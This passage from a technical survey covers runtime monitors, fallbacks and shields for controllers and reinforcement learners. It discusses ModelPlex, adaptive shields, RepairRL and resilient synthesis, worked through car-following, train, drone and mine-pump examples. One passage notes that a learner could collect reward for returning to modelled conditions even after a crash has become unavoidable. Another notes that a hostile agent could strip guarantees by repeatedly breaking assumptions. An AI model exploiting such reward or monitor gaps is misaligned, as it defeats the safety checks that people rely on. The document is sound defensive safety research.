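In their 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback as any controller whose commands always pass the controller monitor, so it only does things the verified controller could also have done. They prove two theorems about what happens when such a fallback takes over after an alarm.

One theorem covers the case where the learner proposes a command that fails the controller monitor. If the invariant holds and the fallback replaces that command before it takes effect, the invariant still holds after the physics have run. This follows because the verified controller could have chosen the fallback's command, so that command and the physics together form an ordinary run of the model, and every run of the model preserves the invariant.

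The other theorem is about the model monitor. Suppose the system is measured at 0 s, 0.5 s and 1 s. The invariant holds at 0 s, the change from 0 s to 0.5 s passes the monitor, and the change from 0.5 s to 1 s fails it. By the theorem, if the fallback takes over from the state at 0.5 s, the invariant holds afterwards. The invariant holds at 0.5 s because the first change passed the monitor. From there, the fallback's command and the physics again form a run of the model, so the invariant continues to hold.

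The theorem for model violations is correct but offers little protection against another agent's breach, because it assumes the fallback starts at 0.5 s, before the breach, while the alarm goes off at 1 s. Mitsch and Platzer state this condition themselves, writing that model violations "would be recoverable in the model" if the fallback intervened at the start of the violation. They also criticise monitors that check only the safety property, because a physical system cannot turn back time, and the same objection applies here.

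In the two-car example, the leader starts to brake at 8 m/s² when the follower is 10 m behind and has just decided to hold its speed. Half a second later, the leader is doing 16 m/s, the gap is 9 m and the alarm goes off. The invariant now requires a gap of 12 m, so it no longer holds. Even if the leader then eases off to 6 m/s² and the follower brakes at once, the follower would need 33.3 m to stop and has only 30.3 m.

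Even an immediate fallback is not always enough, because the theorem also assumes that the motion after the fallback takes over obeys the model. Suppose the follower is 5 m behind at the same speed. The invariant holds, and the shield brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the leader begins to brake at 8 m/s². The follower needs 33.3 m to stop but has only 30 m, so it crashes because the leader keeps breaking the assumption.

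A fallback after a breach is thus only sure to work if the invariant still holds when it takes over and the other agents keep to the model from then on. The monitor can check the first condition by evaluating the invariant with the latest measurements, but no monitor can check whether the other agents will keep to the model. If the follower had been 30 m behind, the gap after half a second would have been 29 m, more than the 12 m it needs. The prediction monitor ensures in advance that the invariant check will succeed, provided the deviation stays within the stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer say in the 2016 article that without such a bound, the fallback is only a best effort to reduce the risk.

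### Monitors for games

ModelPlex works on hybrid systems, which are models without an opponent. A hybrid system may contain free choices, but it does not distinguish the controlled agent's choices from those of others. The games behind shields make this distinction, so ModelPlex cannot handle them directly.

For a system, ⟨α⟩Υ⁺ means that some run produces the observed change, but for a game it means that one player can force the change, whatever the other does. The follower cannot force the leader to slow down from 20 to 18 m/s, so the condition would fail and the monitor would raise an alarm, even though the leader is allowed to brake that way.

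Treating both players' choices as free doesn't work either. The rules of the two-car game allow the follower any acceleration between −b and A, even 1 m behind the leader, so a monitor based on the rules alone would pass a command to accelerate there. The winning strategy is needed to tell which legal moves are safe.

Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, solve this by inlining the winning strategy, which means replacing the player's choices in the game with the strategy's moves. In their example, two players push or pull a cart on a track. The opponent picks L and then the protected player picks R, each either −1 or 1, and the cart moves at speed L + R. The protected player wants the cart to stay where it is, so its winning strategy is to pick the opposite of L. Inlining replaces the choice of R with `R := −L`. Only the opponent's choice is left, so the result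 is an ordinary system in which the cart stays put in every run. ModelPlex could derive a monitor from this system that requires R to be −L and the position to be unchanged.

For the two cars, one round of the inlined game could look like this:

```
( a_f := −b   ∪   ( ?(gap > required gap) ; a_f := 0 ) ) ;
a_l := * ; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A) ;
both cars move for at most ρ
```

The symbol ∪ means a choice between two options. The follower may always brake, and it may hold its speed if the gap is large enough. The controller monitor comes from the first line. The model monitor also checks the leader's acceleration, because the model still includes the leader's test.

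The cart's strategy allows exactly one reply to each move, so a learner behind its monitor would have nothing to learn. To give the learner a choice, the designers have to inline a strategy that allows several replies and prove that each one is safe.

Bohrer and Platzer prove that a winning strategy for a game can be turned into a system, which engineers had long assumed. To show that their method of doing this is correct, they define a refinement relation between games, which holds if every winning strategy for one game carries over to the other. They work in a constructive version of game logic, in which a proof that a player can win also provides a strategy that a computer can carry out. The strategy is needed because games can express more than systems can, and a game can be translated into a system only once someone has found a winning strategy.

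### Tool support

Tools for generating run-time monitors are fairly mature. KeYmaera X generates controller monitors automatically and proves them correct as it does so. In the 2016 tests, it took 3.3 s for a cruise control system and 23.4 s for a ground robot, producing monitors with 78 and 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Model monitors can be much longer because they also describe the physics. An older version of the prover, with a good deal of manual work, produced one with 1,111 operators for the same cruise control system. Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always find the monitors for models that have no nested loops and whose differential equations have simple solutions.

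The 2018 version also handles imperfect sensors and actuators. In simulations of a water tank, a train and the two aircraft, with random actuator disturbances and perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors they made some mistakes. The tests also included road traffic and robot models, but did not simulate them. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the monitors into machine code. Platzer describes the result as a program that a chain of theorem provers has verified from start to finish.

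Support for games is much less developed. Bohrer and Platzer wrote in 2020 that it was far behind the support for systems, and called their own result an answer "in principle". According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work has used constructive hybrid games as a new foundation for verified programs, making them more robust and covering a wider range of models. A team that wants a monitor for a game-derived shield today can also write the inlined system by hand, as above, prove it safe in KeYmaera X, and use ModelPlex to generate the monitor.

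### Letting the learner speculate

When a model monitor fails, ModelPlex hands control to a fallback that comes from the same model that has just turned out to be wrong. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed an alternative for learning agents called justified speculative control. As long as the model monitor passes, the learner may pick only actions that the controller monitor allows, so the safety proof covers it even while it is still learning. When the model monitor fails, the learner may pick any action, and it tries to get back to a situation that the model describes.

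The case for this freedom is that the restriction was only justified by the proof. Once the proof no longer applies, the actions it used to allow are not necessarily safer than the rest. In the two-car game, the follower may not brake harder than b = 6 m/s², because the designers chose a cautious value for its brakes. Suppose that today the road is dry and the car can manage 9 m/s². After the leader brakes at 8 m/s² from 10 m ahead, a follower that sticks to 6 m/s² hits it at about 7 m/s. A follower that brakes at 9 m/s² from the moment of the alarm stops 2.8 m behind it. The controller monitor would have rejected the command that prevents the crash. (The designers could have allowed harder braking from the start, but they cannot foresee every case in which their model forbids the best response.)

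The same freedom lets the learner do much worse. If it holds its speed, it hits the leader at almost 13 m/s. In the 6 m/s² case, about 1.6 s pass between the alarm and the crash, which is enough for only four decisions at half-second intervals. The learner would need to have practised such situations in simulation beforehand, and practice only helps if the simulated breaches resemble the real one. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields also stop filtering when the environment leaves the model, by entering a "paradise state", but here the monitor signals the change, so the learner can switch to a different goal.

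The learner cannot always reach that goal. If the follower's own sensors or brakes depart from the model, careful driving may bring it back to familiar conditions. But if the leader is braking too hard, the follower cannot make it ease off. The model monitor's check will pass again as soon as the leader does ease off, even if the follower is by then too close to avoid a collision. A learner rewarded for returning to modelled behaviour could therefore earn its reward even when it can no longer avoid a crash, unless its designers also reward it for keeping its distance.

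Fulton and Platzer's evidence for the method comes from a model of adaptive cruise control that is far simpler than real traffic. The safety proof covers the learner only while the model monitor passes. The ModelPlex article says "all bets are off" for a system that no longer fits its model. Platzer's later overview describes the 2018 method as a verified sandbox for reinforcement learning, and says a 2019 successor steers back towards safety when the system leaves the well-modelled part of its behaviour.

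## Revising the assumed adversary during operation

Suppose the leader is 30 m ahead when it brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second and then returns to 20 m/s. The gap is still 29 m when the model monitor reports the breach, and the follower's invariant holds. But if the shield keeps assuming a limit of 6 m/s², it will later let the learner reduce the gap to 10 m, even though the leader has already exceeded that limit. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² again, to a stop, the follower hits it at about 7 m/s.

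The case for revising the adversary model is that a breach of its assumptions is evidence about the particular agent that committed it, and if the breach was harmless, the shield still has time to use that evidence. A fallback is sure to work only if the other agents keep to the model afterwards, which is more likely once the model includes what they have just done.

A single stop harder than 6 m/s² proves that the assumed limit is wrong, although an hour of gentle driving can't confirm it. The hard stop doesn't establish the true limit either. If the shield raises its assumed limit to 8 m/s², the follower keeps a gap of 18.3 m at 20 m/s, but it still hits the leader at about 6 m/s if the leader brakes at 9 m/s².

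A shield can start with wide assumed limits on other agents' behavior and narrow them as measurements come in, or start with narrow limits and widen them after a breach. Narrowing the limits enlarges the winning region, so a state that was safe stays safe. Widening them shrinks it, and the machine may already be outside the smaller region.

### Narrowing the limits inside a verified family

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with wide bounds on unknown quantities and narrows them during operation. The designers write a model containing these unknowns and prove it safe for every value they could take. The controller uses only the upper and lower bounds. Because the designers finish all the proofs beforehand, an update at run time only changes a few numbers in a formula.

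One example is a train that has to stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are not known exactly. If θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, full braking at a commanded rate B slows the train by at least θ_low·B − φ_high. Suppose B is 4 m/s², θ_low starts at 0.7 and φ_high starts at 0.3. The train is then guaranteed to slow at 2.5 m/s² or more, so from 30 m/s the shield must allow 180 m for stopping. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.95 and lower φ_high to 0.05, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 3.75 m/s² and 120 m is enough.

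Because the measurements are noisy, a bound derived from them may be wrong. Feng and colleagues account for this with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designers accept, and each new bound uses up part of it. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the unknown quantity stays constant, the average of n measurements needs a margin of z·σ/√n, where z depends on how much of the budget the bound uses. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2. With σ = 1 m/s², a single measurement needs a margin of 5.2 m/s², which is too large to be useful for a train that brakes at 4 m/s². The average of a hundred measurements needs only 0.52 m/s².

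A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to average. It has no access to the measured values when it chooses, because otherwise it could select only the favourable ones.

The main theorem guarantees that a whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the budget, if the run starts inside the invariant and the environment is "compatible" with the model. An environment is compatible if one fixed choice of the unknowns explains all the motion and the noise follows the stated distribution.

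In four simulated case studies, agents with adaptive shields never crashed at the standard budgets. In the aircraft study, the agent with an adaptive shield earned an average return of 6.6, compared with 4.5 for an agent whose shield had fixed bounds. An agent without a shield earned 6.7 but crashed 987 times during training. In a train test with noisy sensors, raising the budget from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes during training.

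All these environments were compatible, so the results don't show what happens when no value of the unknowns fits. The software replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one, so if the rails ice over halfway through a run and θ falls to 0.5, the shield keeps using 0.95.

### Ruling out candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) keeps a finite list of complete models instead of bounds. Each model on the list has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The learner may take only actions that every controller monitor accepts. After each step, the software deletes any model that could not have produced the observed change, so the learner is gradually allowed more actions.

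This approach was tested on cruise control, with an unknown factor p that multiplies the relative acceleration the car commands. Suppose p could be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s. If it can command 4 m/s² of braking, it must at first assume that it will get only 2 m/s² and allow 25 m to stop closing. If it brakes and measures 3 m/s², only p = 0.75 remains, and 16.7 m is enough at the same closing speed. One version of the algorithm rules out models faster by favouring safe actions for which the remaining models predict different results.

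The simulation ran for 1,000 episodes, each with a randomly chosen constant error. The learner never crashed, while a learner using justified speculative control, which may take any action after its only model fails, crashed 204 times. The safety theorem requires that one model on the list is accurate. That model always passes its own monitor, so the software never deletes it, and the learner never takes an action the model forbids.

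This works well for a physical constant but much less well for limits on another driver. Suppose the three models limit the leader's braking to 6, 8 and 10 m/s². Any behaviour that fits the 6 m/s² model also fits the other two, so gentle driving never removes the 10 m/s² model, and the follower has to keep a 23.3 m gap throughout. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the software deletes the 6 m/s² model, but the required gap stays the same because the 10 m/s² model already determined it.

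If the leader brakes at 12 m/s², all three models fail and the list is empty. Every action then counts as safe because there are no models left to check it against, so the basic algorithm stops filtering actions, much as Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does in its paradise state. The theorem assumes this never happens, but a real system would need a fallback for it.

### A confidence value for the predicted person

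Sometimes there is no winning strategy against a worst-case adversary. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, consider a drone that flies at up to 0.25 m/s in a small room where a person walks at about 1 m/s, so a person who wanted to catch the drone could. The drone therefore predicts where the person will go and adjusts how much weight it gives to the prediction.

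The prediction assumes that the person is heading for a known goal. It gives each possible step a score Q, which is higher for steps that lead to shorter routes, and makes the probability of a step proportional to e^(βQ). She almost always takes the best step if β is large, and moves at random if β is 0. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of confidence in the model, whereas researchers traditionally call it a measure of rationality. For example, a person who walks around a coffee spill is acting rationally, but a drone that doesn't know about the spill will predict her path poorly.

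The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after each movement it observes. A simplified version has only two values, 10 and 0.05, which are equally likely at first. The person takes 1 m steps forward, back, left or right, and her goal is far ahead, so a sideways step scores 1 less than a forward step and a backward step scores 2 less. A step to the left has a probability of about 0.00005 if β = 10, but about 0.25 if β = 0.05. After one such step, the probability of β = 10 falls from 50% to about 0.02%, and the predicted positions spread in all directions. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so the drone keeps further away from her.

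Since there are only about ten values, designers could also compute in advance where the person might be for each one and have the drone look up the result. Fisac and colleagues instead compute these predictions during the flight, and compute in advance only how far the drone can stray from its planned path.

In one experiment, 48 recorded walks by 16 people were replayed to a simulated drone. When people walked around a spill that the model left out, the drone that adapted β kept a greater distance from them than drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal that the model left out, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, which matches the method's assumption that people don't.

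The resulting certificate holds only if the model, with some value of β, describes the person. Even the lowest confidence, β = 0, does not cover the worst case. It gives her a (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, chance of taking four steps in a row straight towards the drone. This is below the 1% threshold, although someone curious about the drone may do this. Fisac and colleagues also approximate the collision risk of a whole path by the risk at its most dangerous moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as its predictions change.

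### Filters that depend on a belief

Designers can also build an estimate of the opponent into the safety filter itself. They solve the game with an extra input that describes what kind of opponent the machine faces or what that opponent has done so far. For example, the 2026 filter LEAP-CBF bases its decisions on how much effort the opponent has left.

In the aircraft study by Feng and colleagues, the extra input is whether an intruder follows the collision-avoidance rules. The two aircraft will meet in 40 s, and the shield must ensure that they are at least 500 m apart vertically when they do. If the intruder complies and starts below the protected aircraft, it never accelerates upward. If it doesn't comply, it may accelerate at 3 m/s², so with 30 s to go the shield must add 3 × 30²/2 = 1,350 m to the greatest height the intruder could reach.

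Two tests check whether the intruder is compliant: a radio call at 5 s and an analysis of its path at 10 s. Each has a 10⁻⁴ probability of classifying a non-compliant intruder as compliant. That is too high for a budget of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both tests make this error is only 10⁻⁸. If both indicate compliance, the shield can drop the 1,350 m, and the protected aircraft can make a milder manoeuvre.

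On the road, a belief about the leader's braking limit helps only if the evidence arrives before the danger. Suppose the follower assumes a limit of 6 m/s² and switches to 8 m/s² when it sees harder braking. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, the invariant for the new limit then requires a gap of 17.3 m. The gap shrinks by 1 m during that half second, so it must have been 18.3 m at the start. A shield with a fixed limit of 8 m/s² would have kept the same gap, so the belief has not let the follower drive any closer.

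The follower does gain if it recognises the type of vehicle in advance. If a camera identifies a loaded lorry that cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², the follower can follow it at 10 m and keep 23.3 m behind other vehicles. The guarantee then depends on the camera identifying vehicles correctly.

### Repairing a logical specification

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, widen the adversary model after a breach by rewriting the assumptions of a GR(1) specification. Their method is called RepairRL. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two guarantees:

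- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

It also has two assumptions. Pumping for two steps in a row brings the water down, and high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off. RepairRL then goes through six steps:

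1. **Detect.** A checker compares every observation with the assumptions and reports that high water and methane have occurred together.
2. **Pause.** The system suspends the agent's normal operation, because the old shield no longer guarantees anything.
3. **Weaken the assumptions.** A program that learns logical rules from examples looks for weaker assumptions that allow the observed sequence of events. Here it deletes the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
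4. **Test realizability.** A synthesis tool checks whether any strategy can meet all the guarantees under the new assumptions. If one exists, the system skips the next step. In the mine there is none.
5. **Weaken the guarantees.** The tool produces a counter-strategy, an example of how the environment can force a failure. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, repeating the process until a strategy exists. The first guarantee becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".
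6. **Resynthesize.** The tool computes a new winning region, and with it a new shield.

In step 5, the water rule gives way because Georgescu and colleagues assume that pumping in methane is the greater danger. Logic alone does not determine which guarantee should give way.

Their soundness theorem starts from a realizable specification with assumptions A and guarantees G, and from an observed trace τ that violates A. It states that the repair produces new assumptions A′ and guarantees G′ such that:

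- τ satisfies A′.
- The new specification is realizable, which means that the system has a strategy that ensures all of G′ whenever the environment satisfies A′.
- Every infinite trace that satisfies A also satisfies A′.
- Every infinite trace that satisfies G also satisfies G′.

After a repair, the shield guarantees G′ under A′. The theorem doesn't limit how much of G the repair can remove. A specification with no guarantees would meet all four conditions, although the algorithm tries smaller changes first.

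The experiments trained agents in environments that satisfied the original assumptions and tested them in environments that did not. The mine-pump reward includes electricity costs, which vary over time. The other test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that the submarine uses 1 unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it uses 2 per step once the level falls to 48. The table shows the results after the assumptions broke.

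| Agent | Mine pump: success | Mine pump: reward | Seaquest: success | Seaquest: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0% | −672 | 0% | 0 |
| Learner with the original shield | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Learner with a shield repaired in advance | not tested | not tested | 100% | 76 |
| Learner with RepairRL | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |
| Constrained policy optimization, a safe-learning method without a shield | 1% | −780 | 100% | 20 |
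| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 | not tested | not tested |

A run in the mine succeeds if it satisfies the repaired guarantees, which no controller built for the original ones could be expected to do. A Seaquest run only has to keep the oxygen from running out. RepairRL was the only learning method that succeeded in both tests. In the mine, it also did much better than the fixed controller, but that test had no learner whose shield had been repaired in advance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from repairing online. The Seaquest test did include such a learner, which earned a higher average reward than RepairRL, though the error margins overlap. RepairRL's Seaquest reward fell from 225 in training to 59 after the breach.

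The Seaquest repair deleted two of the four guarantees about rescuing divers, those for the two deepest levels. It had to delete the deepest one because a submarine can't reach the bottom and return on a full tank of 64 units. Diving 4 units of depth per step, the submarine reaches depth 64 with 48 units left in the tank and the bottom, at depth 92, with 34. Surfacing from the bottom takes 23 steps and uses 46 units.

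The engineers had also made this repair easier than one for an event they had not foreseen, because their specification already included a variable for the faster oxygen use, a rule for its effect, and, for each oxygen level, an assumption that the faster rate would not start there. The repair deleted the assumption for one level, so if the faster rate starts at 30 units next time, it will break another assumption and the system will have to repair the specification again.

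### Whether the current state is still safe

A shield may correct its model of the leader too late, when the cars are already so close that no action is safe. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² when the follower is 10 m behind, half a second later the gap is 9 m, but the corrected invariant requires 17.3 m. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof that tighter bounds never turn a permitted state into a forbidden one. They can do so because their bounds never widen.

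Georgescu and colleagues claim that the new winning region always contains the current state. They infer this from two parts of the theorem, that the observed trace satisfies A′ and that G′ is no stricter than G, but neither part implies it. The observed trace can satisfy A′ and still end in a state outside the new winning region. Realizability doesn't rule this out, because it only concerns a system that starts from its initial state. Their proof sketch treats the observed trace as if the new shield had produced it, but the old shield did.

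Seaquest is a counterexample. Under the original assumptions, a submarine at the bottom with 30 units of oxygen is safe, because it needs only 23 to surface. If oxygen use then doubles, the submarine needs 46 and cannot survive. The experiment didn't include this case, because the faster rate always started at 48 units, which is enough to surface from any depth. In the mine, the claim holds because the repaired rules leave at least one permitted pump setting in every state. In other systems, the software would have to check that the current state is in the new winning region before handing control back to the learner.

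### What protects the machine during a repair

RepairRL pauses the agent during the repair. In a simulator the environment pauses too, but a real mine would keep filling with water. At the fastest inflow in the model, the water rises from the high-water mark to its maximum in four steps. Similarly, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m during each second of repair.

Georgescu and colleagues don't report how long their repairs took, but they warn that the repair loop could become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs. The Seaquest specification has 25 yes-or-no variables, or about 34 million combinations. Until the repair is finished, the machine needs another fallback, and one that relies on the broken assumption may be unsafe. Engineers can avoid the wait by computing strategies for several weaker assumptions in advance and switching among them, but they must guess which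 assumptions will break.

The other methods do their heavy computation beforehand. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the whole shield added at most about 2.4 ms per simulation step, and Fisac and colleagues update their confidence values in real time. Even a fast update needs enough observations to work.

### Agents that behave well at first

In Feng and colleagues' aircraft study, the intruder either complies for the whole flight or not at all. Suppose an intruder that starts below the protected aircraft passes both compliance tests in level flight, then accelerates upward at 3 m/s². Even with the model's speed limit of 50 m/s, it can climb almost 1,100 m in the remaining 30 s, more than twice the required separation. The shield would keep its old bound on the intruder's final height, because it can only tighten that bound. The pilot need not be hostile, and may just have stopped following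 an advisory.

The confidence value of Fisac and colleagues has a similar weakness, which they reduce by letting old evidence fade. In the simplified version with two values of β, after ten steps towards the goal, one step to the left still leaves the probability of β = 10 at about 99%. Only a second step to the left brings it down to about 2%. If the software moves each probability 5% of the way back towards 50% before every update, the probability of β = 10 starts each update at 97.5% or less, and a single step to the left reduces it to less than 1%.

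Good behaviour can't mislead Fulton and Platzer's algorithm in this way, because the algorithm deletes a model only when an observation contradicts it, and a leader that brakes gently never contradicts the 10 m/s² model. The algorithm's earlier deletions can still be wrong for a new situation, so in one test, where a car passes an intersection and then a pedestrian crossing, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of models before the crossing.

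An agent can exploit RepairRL by deliberately breaking assumptions, though it gains nothing by behaving well first. Each breach may remove another guarantee from the specification, and the repair procedure has no step that restores guarantees when conditions return to normal. After a single breach in Seaquest, the shield no longer has to preserve the chance of rescuing the deepest divers, even if oxygen use never changes again. To prevent a hostile agent from removing the guarantees one by one, designers would have to mark some of them as off-limits to repair.

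## Controllers that keep partial guarantees

RepairRL weakens a specification after a breach, so the machine needs another fallback until the new shield is ready. Designers can avoid this gap for some breaches by building a controller that tolerates them from the start. If another agent slightly exceeds its assumed limits, the machine loses a little of its safety margin and keeps using the same controller.

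If the leader brakes at 6.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 6 m/s², it stops from 20 m/s in 30.8 m rather than 33.3 m. A follower that keeps 13 m behind, instead of the required 10 m, still stops 0.4 m short of the leader with ordinary braking. A model monitor would report a breach, but the fallback could do no better because the follower is already braking as hard as its designers allow. Frequent switching can also limit a machine's performance, as it did for Oh and colleagues' four-legged robot.

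A conditional guarantee stops holding once its assumption is broken, whether the lead vehicle brakes at 6.1 m/s², just over the assumed limit, or hits a concrete barrier. Tolerant controllers are meant to keep most of the guarantee in the first case and less of it in the second.

### When a system still owes its guarantees

Researchers in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from written requirements, have proposed several rules for what a system must still guarantee after the environment breaks an assumption. *DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) expresses many of them in a single notation. The table applies four of the rules to a run of 12 time steps in which an assumption fails at steps 3, 9 and 10.

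| Rule | When the system must meet its guarantees | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Be correct | While the assumptions have always held | 1–2 |
| Be currently correct | Whenever the assumptions hold now | 1–2, 4–8, 11–12 |
| (k,b)-resilience, with k = 1 and b = 4 | While at most k violations have occurred between recovery periods of at least b steps | 1–9 |
| Never give up | Whenever a chosen hard rule applies; at other steps it tries | Depends on the hard rule |

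"Be correct" is the conditional guarantee again. "Be currently correct" is extremely demanding if the failure is permanent. After a collision, the guarantee "the cars have not collided" can never hold again. The follower must satisfy that guarantee if the leader returns to gentle driving, so it must also avoid colliding while the leader is breaking the assumption. Unless something limits the breach, the follower needs the full 43.3 m that covers an instant stop. The rule suits guarantees that a system can restore, such as answering each request at the next step.

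Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu proposed (k,b)-resilience, which requires a system to keep its guarantees despite up to k assumption violations between recovery periods. A recovery period is a stretch of at least b steps without a violation. For example, suppose k is 1 and violations occur at steps 3, 9 and 10. The system tolerates the violation at step 3, and steps 4 to 8 form a recovery period, so it also tolerates the one at step 9. The violation at step 10 is the second since the recovery period, so the system no longer has to keep its guarantees from then on. Bloem and colleagues report that the method can also identify assumptions that can be violated without harm. Where tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, it finds all the best trade-offs for the engineer to choose from.

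"Never give up" applies when the system cannot guarantee success. For example, a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes may be able to serve many more, as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once. Standard synthesis considers only that worst case, so it treats the guarantee as impossible and may produce a controller that makes no attempt to meet it. Bloem and colleagues point out that many robust methods have a milder form of this fault, because they also optimise only for the worst case.

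DCSYNTH uses soft requirements, which the controller satisfies when it can, in an order of priority that the engineer sets. In one test, six devices share a connection and the controller serves one at a time, so it cannot answer all six within 2 cycles. When the 2-cycle limit was a soft requirement, with device 6 first in priority and device 5 second, the worst-case wait was 2 cycles for device 6 and 3 for device 5, and the other four had no upper limit.

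That version of the tool picks the best output one step at a time, so meeting a guarantee now may prevent the system from meeting it later. Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers*, instead choose the outputs that satisfy the guarantee most often over a number of future steps, averaged over all possible inputs. They combine this with a hard guarantee under weakened assumptions, and advise engineers to weaken the assumptions as far as possible while a controller still exists. In their tests, this optimization greatly raised the average, and the hard guarantee determined what the controller ensured in the worst case. Some controllers had the same average but met the guarantee on different inputs, so the average alone can't show which breaches a controller tolerates.

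### Counting the breaches a controller survives

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, compute how many disturbances a system can survive from each state, and a strategy that achieves this number from every state. A disturbance can replace the result of the system's move with a different one. They treat disturbances as rare events but assume nothing about how often they occur. Their work extends earlier results on safety games by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada to a much wider range of goals.

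A strategy is k-resilient if it wins whenever fewer than k disturbances occur. The resilience of a state is the largest k that any strategy achieves from that state. A value of 0 means the system cannot ensure a win even without disturbances, and a value of 1 means it can ensure a win only if none occur.

Suppose the gap between the two cars is at most four cells, and the cars collide at zero and stay there. In each round the follower either holds its gap or closes up by one cell. A leader that keeps to the adversary model doesn't change the gap, but each breach costs one cell. The computation goes as follows:

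1. **Start.** Zero cells gets the value 0, because the follower has already lost.
2. **Disturbance update.** If a disturbance can move the game from one state to another with value r, the first state gets at most r + 1. One cell therefore gets the value 1.
3. **Risk update.** A state also gets the value r if the opponent can use permitted moves to force the game into a state with value r or less, or if the system cannot reach its goal without entering one. Here nothing changes, because the follower can always hold its gap.
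4. **Repeat.** The next disturbance updates give two cells the value 2, three cells the value 3 and four cells the value 4.

With a gap of four cells, the follower survives three breaches and crashes at the fourth. The best strategy is to hold the gap. A follower that closes up to one cell also wins if there are no breaches, so ordinary synthesis may choose either strategy, even though a single breach causes a crash from one cell.

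The risk update matters if the adversary model lets the leader slow down whenever the gap is four cells, reducing the gap to three. The leader can then force the follower into a state with value 3 without violating the model, so a gap of four cells also gets the value 3.

Some states have no finite limit. A follower that has pulled into a lay-by survives any number of the leader's breaches, even infinitely many. An intermediate value covers systems that survive any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many. For example, a robot might have to deliver coffee repeatedly, with every disturbance sending it back to the kitchen. If the disturbances eventually stop, deliveries resume, but if they never stop, the robot may never deliver again.

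Neider and colleagues use a "rigged game" to find the states that survive infinitely many disturbances. In this game, the opponent decides before each of the system's moves whether a disturbance occurs. This amounts to including the breach in the adversary model, as designers do when they assume limits that no agent can exceed. The follower loses the rigged game from all four cells, because the leader can take one in every round. Resilience values are useful when no strategy wins against the wider adversary model but some survive longer than others.

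The extra computation is modest, since the number of ordinary games to solve grows at most linearly with the number of states. For a large class of goals, the resulting strategies need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies.

However, the values depend only on the number of disturbances. If the follower could regain one cell in every breach-free round, the values would stay the same, because four breaches might come in a row. (k,b)-resilience does account for recovery. A follower that starts with four cells and regains one per breach-free round survives indefinitely, as long as at most three breaches occur between recovery periods of three rounds. The size of a breach also matters, since the values for one to four cells would be 1, 1, 2 and 2 if each breach removed two cells.

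The method also needs a list of possible disturbances. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, generate this list automatically for machines that move continuously. The designer sets a normal limit on the size of disturbances and a higher one for occasional spikes. The software divides the states into a grid and works out which squares the machine can reach under each limit. Moves that are possible only under the higher limit go on the list.

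One example is an office robot that fetches coffee and sometimes slips on spilled water. If the designers assume that water may be anywhere at any time, no controller can guarantee the deliveries. If they ignore water, the robot may slip and bump into a door frame. The resilient controller is correct on a dry floor and keeps away from door frames where it can. For the two cars, the normal limit could be 6 m/s² and the higher one 10 m/s². The method needs no probabilities, but it treats a spike to 6.1 m/s² the same as one to 10 m/s² and guarantees nothing above the higher limit.

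### When the loss depends on the size of the breach

In control engineering, input-to-state safety relates the loss of safety to the size of the disturbance. Shishir Kolathaya and Aaron Ames developed it in 2018 for safety filters that use a function h(x) of the state x, which is zero at the edge of the region where the machine should stay and positive inside it. In a simple version, as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed limit, the controller ensures that h falls no faster than αh, where α is a positive constant, so the machine may approach the edge but never crosses it.

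Now suppose the disturbance exceeds its limit, which makes h fall faster by at most δ. Then

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

When h has dropped to −δ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further. A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore always satisfies

h(x) ≥ −δ/α

The general definition replaces δ/α with γ(δ), where δ is the largest disturbance and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The machine stays in the larger region where h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0. Designers can keep collisions out of this region by putting the edge h = 0 far enough from contact. If contact occurs at h = −c, they need γ(δ) < c, or δ/α < c in the simple version.

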